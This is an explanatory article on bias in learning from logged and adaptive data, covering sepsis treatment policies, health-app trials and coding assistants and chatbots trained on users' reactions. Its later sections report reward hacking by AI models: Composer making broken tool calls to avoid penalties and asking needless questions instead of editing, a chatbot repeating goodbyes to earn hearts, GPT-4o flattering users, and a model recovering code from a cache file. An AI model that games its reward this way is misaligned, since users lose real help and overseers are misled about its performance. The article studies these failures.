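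The reward is another weakness. It gave one point for each hour survived, took away 20 for death, and added points when a patient's condition improved. The Bottom Line points out that, counting only survival and death, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44. When the OVISS researchers gave the other parts of the reward equal weight, the learned policy no longer scored better than the doctors.

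### Tests on new patients

Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04, from earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The OVISS estimate of about 0.90 lies within this interval, so the trials don't contradict it, but they don't confirm that vasopressin saves lives either. Supporters of the OVISS policy can reasonably argue that those trials did not tailor the timing to each patient.

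A randomised trial called VASSPR addresses part of this question. Its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes two fixed rules for starting vasopressin, one when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and the other when it reaches 0.4. Hospitals switch between the rules in a random order, and doctors can depart from the assigned rule when a patient needs something different. The trial can show whether starting earlier, which is central to the OVISS recommendation, helps on average. It does not test whether a learned policy can time vasopressin for each patient better than a simple threshold.

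The evaluations of the AI Clinician, OVISS and the delirium, steroid and diuretic policies all used past records. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. Lee, Chung and colleagues planned to first compare their system's recommendations with doctors' decisions on new patients, then consider a small trial if the results were promising.

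A hospital that adopted such a system could also randomise individual decisions, choosing by coin flip between two doses that the doctor and the system both rated acceptable. This would avoid hidden confounding and would not require records that match the policy at every step, but it would measure the effect of one dose at a time instead of the whole policy.

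## HeartSteps, a health app that may have learned from chance

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Five times a day, at times the user has chosen, it randomises whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment. A Fitbit tracker counts the user's steps over the next 30 minutes, and the app updates its policy every night. A badly timed walking suggestion does little harm, so researchers can experiment far more freely than doctors treating sepsis can.

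*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's learning algorithm, designed for a 90-day trial with people with slightly high blood pressure. The algorithm learns separately for each person, so it has at most 450 decisions to learn from. The step counts are also noisy, because people walk or sit still for many reasons and the tracker can count hand movements as steps. With so little data, a few walks that happened to follow a useless suggestion could make it look effective.

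### Randomising every suggestion

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) defines a micro-randomised trial as a study that randomises an intervention repeatedly over time. The first HeartSteps trial was one. For 42 days, the app had a fixed 30% probability of sending each of 37 sedentary adults a walking suggestion at each of five times a day, which gave up to 7,770 randomised decisions. Such a trial measures the effect of sending one suggestion at one moment, but not the effect of having the app, because every participant has it.

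In the second trial, the probability of sending a suggestion depended on what the app had learned. The algorithm used a version of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. If the evidence so far gave a 70% chance that a suggestion would help at that moment, the app sent one with a probability of about 70%.

Liao and colleagues limited this probability to between 10% and 80%, while a later analysis of the trial gives the limits as 20% and 80%. Either way, the app keeps experimenting however strong its evidence becomes. At 10%, a user who seems to ignore suggestions still gets one about every two days. The limits also keep importance weights from exceeding 10. When the sensors show that someone may be driving, the app sends nothing, and the algorithm excludes those moments from its estimate of the suggestions' effect.

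A suggestion can also prompt a walk now but annoy the user later. In the first trial, suggestions became less effective over the weeks. The algorithm therefore keeps a running total of recent suggestions, which shrinks by 5% between decision times and rises by one whenever the app sends something. It uses this total to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce later activity, and subtracts that reduction from the immediate benefit. One person's data can't support a detailed estimate of the reduction, so the algorithm uses a simplified model and data from the first trial.

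### Separating a suggestion from ordinary walking

Suppose a user takes 1,000 steps in a busy half-hour and 200 in a quiet one, and a suggestion adds 100 steps in either. Half of the decision times are busy, and the app now sends suggestions at 80% of the busy times and 20% of the quiet ones. The user then averages 940 steps after a suggestion and 360 without one. Someone who simply compared these averages would credit each suggestion with 580 steps.

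The algorithm could try to predict ordinary activity and subtract it, but that prediction might be wrong. Liao and colleagues use a technique called action-centring, which relies on the known probabilities instead. Let A be 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of sending one. At a busy time, A − p is 0.2 with a probability of 80% and −0.8 with a probability of 20%. The average of (A − p) × steps is therefore

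0.8 × 0.2 × 1,100 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16.

Dividing by p × (1 − p), which is 0.16, gives the correct effect of 100 steps. The same calculation also gives 100 for quiet times. The user's ordinary steps cancel out however many there are, so predicting them poorly doesn't bias the estimate.

The real algorithm uses the logarithm of the step count and lets the effect depend on a few features, such as the user's location. If those features don't fully describe how the effect varies, the estimate is only approximate. The cancellation also holds only on average. Over a few weeks, one person's busy half-hours may happen to fall mostly after suggestions, and action-centring can't prevent that.

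### Patterns that looked like personalisation

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines the algorithm's forecasts for the 91 people in the second trial. Each forecast is the estimated benefit of sending a suggestion at that moment, after subtracting any later harm, divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. For one user, the forecasts stayed above zero after the first few days, whatever the situation. The algorithm seemed to have learned that suggestions always helped this person. For another user, the forecasts were mostly positive when step counts at that time of day had been steady over the past week, and mostly negative when the counts had varied.

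In graphs like these, each forecast uses all the data behind the one before it, so a few lucky walks early on can keep the forecasts above zero for a long time. A pattern that lasts for weeks therefore looks more convincing than it is, because its hundreds of positive forecasts are not separate pieces of evidence.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the app's own random choices could have produced the patterns:

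1. Give each user a score for the pattern. For the first pattern, the score is the share of days on which the forecast is positive, and a score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counts as notable.
2. Fit a model to the user's record that divides the steps after each decision into ordinary activity, the effect of a suggestion and an unexplained remainder.
3. Delete the effect in question. For the first pattern, suggestions now do nothing. For the second, they still have an effect, but it no longer depends on how steady the step counts were.
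4. Rerun the algorithm on this simulated user from the same starting point. The situations and the unexplained remainders stay as they were, but the app makes its random choices afresh, the model supplies the resulting steps, and the algorithm updates every night.
5. Do this 500 times for each user, and compare the real scores with the simulated ones.

Luck alone can explain a pattern that often appears in the simulated runs. These runs start with the same assumptions from the first trial, so they also account for any optimism in those assumptions.

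### Which patterns survived

The table compares the number of users who had a notable score in the real trial with the numbers in the 500 simulated trials. The totals differ because, for each pattern, Ghosh and colleagues left out users with too little usable data.

| Pattern in the forecasts | Real trial | Simulated trials without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always positive or almost always negative | 18 of 63 users | about 20% had a more extreme number |
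| Almost always positive | 17 of 63 | none had as many |
| Almost always negative | 1 of 63 | all had more |
| Depends on how steady recent step counts were | 39 of 60 | none had as many |
| Depends on whether the user is at home or work | 7 of 12 | none had as many |
| Depends on how much the user had used the app | 4 of 43 | typically had more |

The 18 users in the first row are weak evidence by themselves, since chance could easily produce that many. Separating positive from negative forecasts gives stronger evidence. In simulations where suggestions had no effect, the forecasts were often negative, probably because the algorithm still subtracted a penalty for later annoyance. The real forecasts were nearly all positive, which suggests that many users did respond to suggestions. Ghosh and colleagues made this split to refine the combined result and describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

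They also compared each of the 18 users with that person's own simulated runs. Thirteen had scores that the simulated runs rarely matched, and the other five scores could be due to chance. Some of the 13 may be due to chance too, because testing 63 users at the 5% level would produce about three false positives.

The user whose forecasts were always positive had a score of 1, which never appeared in 500 simulated runs. The second user's score of 0 appeared once. But the paper also shows two randomly chosen simulated runs for the second user, and one scored 0.088, low enough to count as notable. A fairly strong pattern could therefore appear even with no real difference behind it.

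The designers had expected app use to affect who benefits from a suggestion, and the forecasts for some users seemed to fit that expectation. The reruns did not support it, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team might reconsider how it defines the feature. Without the test, the team could have based part of the next version's design on a chance pattern.

### What the reruns cannot test

The simulated users are only as realistic as the model behind them. The model assumes that the effect of a suggestion changes over time only through the features it includes, such as the running total of recent suggestions. It also keeps most of each user's situations fixed, although a suggestion could change how much somebody uses the app later. Ghosh and colleagues varied only the app's random choices, so the results describe these users and not the next group. The reruns also used the final records,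 whereas during the trial some data arrived late and the algorithm worked with estimates.

The test only works on an algorithm that makes random choices, because one that always took the action with the best record would behave the same way in every rerun.

Even a real pattern in the forecasts doesn't show that people walked more overall. The app measures walking in the half-hour after each decision, so a suggestion that moved a five o'clock walk to four o'clock would count as a success. The team is preparing a fifth version of HeartSteps. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early plan to use the person's daily commitment to being active as the reward instead.

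### The hot stove effect

A learning system's log can be misleading even when it is complete and has no hidden confounders. Suppose an app has two messages, A and B, and each gets people to walk half the time. The app sends each message once. It then sends whichever did better a second time, choosing A if there is a tie. The four possible starts are equally likely:

| First results | Message sent again | A's average success rate | B's average success rate |
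|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | A | 75% | 100% |
| Only A succeeds | A | 75% | 0% |
| Only B succeeds | B | 0% | 75% |
| Both fail | A | 25% | 0% |
| Average of the four | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Both messages have a true success rate of 50%, but the average success rate in the log is 43.75% for each. When only A starts well, the app sends it again, and its average tends to fall towards 50%. When only A starts badly, the app doesn't send it again, so its average stays at zero.

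The example follows one in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), which proves more generally that the average for every option is too low in expectation if two conditions hold. A better record must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and the record of an option that isn't chosen must not affect the choice among the others. Many common learning algorithms, including Thompson sampling, meet these conditions.

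The leading option can still look better than it is. In the example, the higher of the two averages is 68.75% in expectation. This doesn't contradict the proof, because different messages lead in different runs. Message A's average is too low across many runs, but anyone who reads only the leader's average in each run will get an estimate that is too high.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The paper suggests that people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change because they repeat what has worked, and so gather too little evidence about options that began badly. Researchers usually attribute this apparent aversion to character or culture. Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*,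 extends the theory to learners that try a poor-looking option less often without abandoning it.

HeartSteps is a learner of this second kind. For a week before the algorithm takes over, the app sends suggestions with a probability of 25%, which gives it about nine to learn from. If the user happens to sit still after most of them, the app will send fewer, so the mistake will take longer to detect. The minimum probability keeps some new evidence coming in. The assumptions from the first trial also help, since they stop a few bad results from changing the forecast too much. An agent that writes itself a rule after one unlucky run may have neither protection.

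### Correcting the averages

Importance weighting removes this bias too, as long as every option keeps some chance of selection, but large weights can again make the estimate from a single run useless.

Nie and colleagues compared three corrections in simulations with 8 to 40 trials, using an algorithm that chose at random 10% of the time. They measured the mean squared error, which combines bias and scatter:

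- Importance weighting made the error 2.4 to 4 times as large as that of the ordinary, biased average.
- Data splitting collects two results each time, uses one to guide later choices and saves the other for the estimate. It removes the bias, but the estimate uses only half the data, and the error was 23–35% larger.
- The researchers' own method looks for the success rates that best explain the results, given the choices that the algorithm made. It removed more than 90% of the bias and reduced the error by 6–48%. But the analyst must know the algorithm's exact rule, and the system must add extra randomness while it collects the data.

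Over longer runs, the bias nearly disappeared without a correction for the algorithm that explored by sometimes choosing at random, but a substantial bias remained even after 1,000 trials for one that always chose the option that looked best so far.

### Oralytics, one policy for 79 toothbrushes

Another way to reduce the influence of luck is to learn from many people at once. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, does this with data from electric toothbrushes. Twice a day, an hour before the user usually brushes, it decides whether to send an encouraging prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial with 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics that ran from September 2023 to July 2024.

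Each person took part for 70 days, which allowed only 140 decisions. Oralytics therefore used one policy for everybody and updated it every Sunday from all participants' data. In simulations based on the trial, participants averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session under the shared policy, compared with 69.4 seconds under separate policies. The difference is reliable within the simulation but too small to matter much for dental health.

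Sharing also lets one participant's lucky week affect the prompts that everyone else receives. Gazi and colleagues explain that the participants' records are no longer independent, so standard methods understate the uncertainty. If the model is also imperfect, ordinary Thompson sampling may never settle on a stable policy, no matter how many people take part, and a repeat of the trial could produce a different policy. To reduce this risk, Oralytics uses a smoother rule, so that a small change in the evidence changes the probability of a prompt only slightly.

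The team also planned for technical failures. On four days, the service went down for 23 or 24 participants, and their phones followed the last schedule they had received. If the system could not calculate a new schedule from its policy, it chose each prompt with a probability of 50%. As a result, the team still knew the probabilities when the software failed and did not have to improvise a change to the algorithm during the trial.

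Trella and colleagues used the same kind of rerun as the HeartSteps researchers to check what Oralytics had learned. They had usable data for 72 participants, and they simulated 500 trials for each of 16 situations. The paper highlights three of these:

| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor recent brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Probably real |
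| Morning, nearly ideal recent brushing, more prompts, app opened | A prompt does not help | Probably real |
| Morning, poor recent brushing, more prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

In the third situation, the estimated benefit rose during the trial, as it would if the algorithm were learning about a real benefit. But simulated trials in which prompts had no benefit in that situation looked almost the same. The 16 situations are combinations of four features in a single model, so they share much of their evidence and are not 16 independent tests.

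The app may also have missed some chances to help. Participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* notes that these times stayed fixed throughout. If someone's routine changed, a prompt could arrive after they had already brushed.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) explains that everyone in the trial received Oralytics. The trial therefore couldn't measure the effect of having the app, and neither could the first HeartSteps trial. Trella and colleagues planned a second phase for spring 2025, a randomised controlled trial with a redesigned algorithm, and used the reruns to help decide what to change.

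## Coding assistants and chatbots trained on users' reactions

Popular coding assistants and chatbots have far more users to learn from than health apps do, so chance is a smaller problem for them. Their makers can train a model on how users react to its answers, such as by keeping the suggested code, complaining or clicking a thumbs-up. But these reactions are rough signs of whether an answer was good, and a model trained on them can learn to get better reactions without giving better answers.

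### A new version of Composer every five hours

Cursor, whose Tab model learned from accepted and rejected suggestions, also makes Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Cursor's coding tool is now called Grok Build (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains Composer on live use.

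Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the result. One of the tests is CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor releases the new version if it shows no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Cursor therefore largely avoids the mismatch that YouTube had to correct with importance weights.

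In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, which compared versions on live users, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so the improvements in them are better evidence that training achieved its target than that the code improved. A model can also raise the share of its edits that stay in the codebase by attempting only safe ones.

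That does not seem to have happened with Tab. It made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate rose 28%, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

### Broken tool calls that escaped the penalty

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward.

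Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1. On a hard task, a valid call leads to success 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training makes valid calls less likely. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, other responses become more likely. Training also pushes down any of those that lead to recorded failures, but it never pushes down a broken call. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, a valid call earns 0.8 on average, so training favours it and broken calls become rarer. The model therefore learns to break its calls only where it usually fails. This can happen without any plan to cheat, as long as the model occasionally breaks a call by accident at the start.

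The training data then look better as the model gets worse. In this example, the model eventually makes broken calls on 80% of hard tasks, and those tasks remain unsolved.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks recorded | 500, of which 450 succeed | 500, of which 450 succeed |
| Hard tasks recorded | 500, of which 100 succeed | 100, of which 20 succeed |
| Tasks discarded | 0 | 400 |
| Success rate in the training data | 55% | 78% |
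| Success rate on all 1,000 tasks | 55% | 47% |

A lender also lacks outcomes for the applicants it rejects, but Composer's training rewarded the model for losing outcomes. The strength of this incentive depends on what the training method compares each reward with. Many methods subtract an average reward. If that average covers all tasks, attempts at hard tasks usually fall below it and the incentive remains. If it covers only the recorded attempts at the same task, the incentive cancels out on average, but training doesn't make broken calls less likely either.

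Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying.

Recording a failure doesn't identify which step caused it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one bad tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward. For the next version, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model, without the hint, to choose its next words as it would with the hint.

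### A controlled test of discarding failures

Cursor did not publish an experiment that isolates this mechanism, but the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) contains one for a similar case. It concerns models that solve maths problems within a length limit. An answer that reaches the limit stops before giving a result and normally counts as wrong. At the start of one training run, about 40% of answers did this. The report shows that

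overall accuracy = (share of answers finished) × (accuracy of finished answers).

The same formula applies to the table above, where 60% × 78% is 47%. When the researchers left unfinished answers out of training, nothing rewarded the model for finishing. The accuracy of finished answers rose, but a growing share of answers ran past the limit, and overall accuracy fell. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking, which means getting a higher reward without doing what the designers wanted. Even with a limit four times as long, the model was no more accurate than one trained with unfinished answers counted as wrong.

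There was a reasonable motive for discarding these answers. *DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising an answer for its length can confuse a model about whether its reasoning was valid. The results since then have been mixed:

- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) kept the practice in earlier training stages, but found that dropping it in the last stage gave shorter answers and better results.
- Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that discarding more of the cut-off answers made a coding model's outputs grow faster towards the limit. Discarding only a random portion of them, and keeping any that had started repeating themselves, worked better than discarding all or none.
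- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many good answers reached the limit that discarding them removed most of the data. Learning stalled with no error message, and the remedy was a higher limit.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong runs in small tests and decided against doing so. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that when a filter depends on what the model does, the mix of training data changes as the model changes, so the model may optimise a different goal from the one its designers chose.

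### Questions in place of edits

In Composer's other reported failure, which involved no missing data, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply.

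A simplified reward for Tab shows how an option worth zero can be useful. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Staying silent is often right for Tab because the programmer can keep typing, but someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug still needs it fixed if Composer does nothing.

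Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question. It will ask a question whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of success, however many questions the user has already answered. If each question had a reward of −0.3 instead, Composer would attempt any edit with at least a 35% chance of success. But a fixed penalty would also discourage useful questions, so a better reward might give a question some credit when it leads to a good edit later. Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code, noticed the decline and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the new formula.

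### Spurious credit and reward exploitation

Spurious credit is a mistake about what caused a reward, and a system can exploit a badly specified reward without making that mistake. Its action does raise the recorded reward, but that reward differs from what the designers want. Composer's broken calls did prevent penalties, and its questions did avoid bad edits. The errors were in Cursor's scoring, which penalized neither broken calls nor unnecessary questions.

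Spurious credit and a badly specified reward can look identical in a log, because in both cases a high reward follows the action and the system repeats it. To tell them apart, engineers could assign the action at random. If the recorded reward doesn't change, the credit was spurious. If the reward rises but users are no better off, the reward is badly specified. Randomisation and importance weighting can correct spurious credit, but not a badly specified reward. A perfect experiment on broken tool calls would only have confirmed that they avoided penalties, so Cursor had to change the scoring.

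*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Meta's AI chatbot using the heart emojis that people add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, and people often add one as they end a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on this prediction, helpfulness and safety. Many of the hearts on goodbyes were probably reactions to the pleasant conversation, so at least some of the credit the reward model gave to goodbyes was spurious. The chatbot could then raise its score by saying goodbye more often.

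| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| High | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

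The rise in hearts was measured in a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version, so training did cause people to give more hearts. Han and colleagues think the main reason was a more cheerful tone. The test compared whole models, so it can't show whether the goodbyes themselves led to any hearts. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the margins of error are probably too narrow. This matters most for the 9.7% increase, which was barely statistically significant.

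Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The model could then get credit for saying goodbye when the user is leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation.

### How flattery passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

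OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. The published evidence therefore does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

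The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released it.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had revealed the problem, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

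If flattery earned the extra approval, this was reward exploitation more than spurious credit. A larger A/B test of the same kind would have measured users' short-term approval more precisely, but still not whether the answers were good for them. eBay's ads had a similar gap between measure and goal, since they caused extra clicks but almost no extra sales. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That goal is better but harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much more difficult to predict from individual responses.

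### What reactions leave out

Most people never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose a chatbot gives equal numbers of frank and flattering answers. People are more often satisfied with the frank answers, but satisfied people are three times as likely to click after a flattering one.

| | Frank answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
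| Thumbs-up | 70 (1% of the satisfied) | 180 (3% of the satisfied) |
| Thumbs-down | 60 (2% of the dissatisfied) | 80 (2% of the dissatisfied) |
| Positive share of clicks | 54% | 69% |

A system trained on users' clicks would flatter them. Importance weighting would correct this if the company knew how likely each person was to click, but that depends on how satisfied the person was, which the company doesn't know for people who never click.

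Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both, partly because users praised the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. The praised requests were of the highest quality in the collection from everyday use, but of the lowest quality in the one from a site where people compare models, and many of the latter were attempts to get around the model's safety rules.

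A user's choice to keep a coding assistant's edit is also ambiguous. Tasks in CursorBench require changes to a median of 181 lines. A programmer who receives that much working but badly organised code may keep it because rewriting it would take hours, and the log will still show a successful edit. GitHub had a related problem with its assistant, Copilot, which it originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text people keep, but this doesn't detect code that they regret keeping.

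Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some faults appear only months later. If it released a new version of Composer every five hours, it would have released about 430 more by the time a bug was found three months after the edit. Even if somebody traced the bug to that edit, the original reward would already have shaped all those versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That would help with faults visible when the work is finished, but not with those that appear later.

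### Learning from what users write

Written replies contain more information than clicks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a language model to label more than 500,000 exchanges between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually moved on to the next task. The labels also recorded whether a complaint was fair, since a user may reject work that followed the instructions.

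A model trained to imitate everything in these conversations scored 41.8% on average across three coding benchmarks. Discarding the criticised parts lowered the score to 37.2%. Keeping them but reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%, probably because criticised work still contains many useful steps.

The best method explicitly made criticised responses less likely and praised ones more likely. On one of these benchmarks it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. That benchmark checks code with software tests, so the model could not have improved its score just by pleasing people. But the feedback came from senior engineers who could recognise bad code, and other users may be less reliable judges.

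Studies have reached different conclusions about whether criticism from ordinary chatbot users helps improve models. Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers that had been improved using this criticism, which helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the usual evaluation method hides the benefit. They asked models to improve answers with and without the user's criticism. In real conversations, the criticism raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

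They then took the cases in which only the answer written with the criticism had fixed the problem, and asked another language model to choose the better answer. It chose the fixed one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. An evaluation that relies on such a judge could therefore show no benefit from feedback even when feedback helps.

The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers inserted themselves, where the automatic check of whether an answer fixed the problem agreed well with human annotators. On real conversations, the agreement was weak. Resolving a complaint also doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the user may be wrong. A filter used to remove complaints that reflected only one person's preferences kept just 48% of all complaints.

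Users' corrections are another source of feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compared several ways of learning from the changes people make to a model's text. No single method was always best, but a combination of them did best in the two areas tested.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues say that cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object to cheating, and their objections in effect serve as bug reports.

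Composer's two failures give this argument little support. Users may well have objected to the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the objections could not affect training. Engineers discovered the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, while the reward was still encouraging the model to ask them. Jackson and colleagues say that improving the score leads to a better model if the reward captures what users want, but the reward failed to do so in both cases.

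The GPT-4o update is mixed evidence on whether people can expose a fault that their clicks reward. Users in the A/B test approved of the model, though some expert testers were more suspicious. After the full release, OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring, including user feedback, to recognise the problem. People can evidently expose such a fault, but by then OpenAI had released the model to a service with 500 million weekly users.

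Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations. When Composer 2.5 had to rebuild deleted features of a program, it once recovered missing code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor's automated monitoring caught this. The Qwen team used filtering and monitoring to reduce the share of coding tasks that its model solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%. Real users still help find faults that nobody thought to monitor for, and Cursor is right that simulated users introduce errors of their own.

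An easy safeguard for either kind of training is to count the cases excluded from the reward. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, the recorded success rate rose from 55% to 78% while the share of discarded tasks rose from zero to 40%. An engineer tracking both figures would have had reason to investigate before any user complained.

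## Agents that write lessons from their own runs

Composer and ChatGPT change when their makers retrain the underlying model on users' reactions. A language-model agent can also learn while its model stays the same. After finishing a task, it writes and stores a lesson, which it reads before similar tasks later. The agent reads the lesson as text along with its instructions, so even a mistaken lesson can affect the very next task.

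In ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model judges whether each run succeeded or failed, and the system then writes up to three lessons from that run. It is instructed to extract what worked after a success, and to consider why the run failed before proposing ways to prevent that after a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and up to three sentences of advice. Writing these lessons is credit assignment in words, usually based on a single run.

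Commercial tools now also use agents' production records to improve them. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, links those records to an optimizer that proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. The optimizer also draws on experts' annotations and evaluations. It was still in preview in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

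### Lessons that helped

*Learning on the Job* shows that an agent can improve when it is told only whether it succeeded at each task. Its agents attempted each of 97 simulated bank customer requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents. One version had no memory, another wrote lessons after learning only whether it had succeeded, and the third also saw the correct actions after each failure. The table gives the results for the model Mistral Large.

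| Feedback after each task | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Success or failure, plus corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |

On the first attempt, when the memories started empty, the three versions solved between five and nine tasks each. By the fourth attempt, the version with verdicts solved 14 and the version with corrections solved 23, while the one without memory had not improved. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

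The design partly protected against spurious credit. After a failure with no correction, the agent could record only what to avoid, because it had no evidence about what would have worked. After a success, the version with corrections received a list of the actions that had changed the bank's records, so that its lesson would not credit only the last one.

The conditions were favourable because the verdicts contained no errors and the same tasks kept returning. A failure always meant that the agent had left the bank's records in the wrong state, so there was usually a real mistake to learn from. In many other jobs, a good decision can fail because a server happened to be busy. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

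### Good decisions with bad luck

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in people in 1988. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether an agent's lessons can carry a similar error into its next decision.

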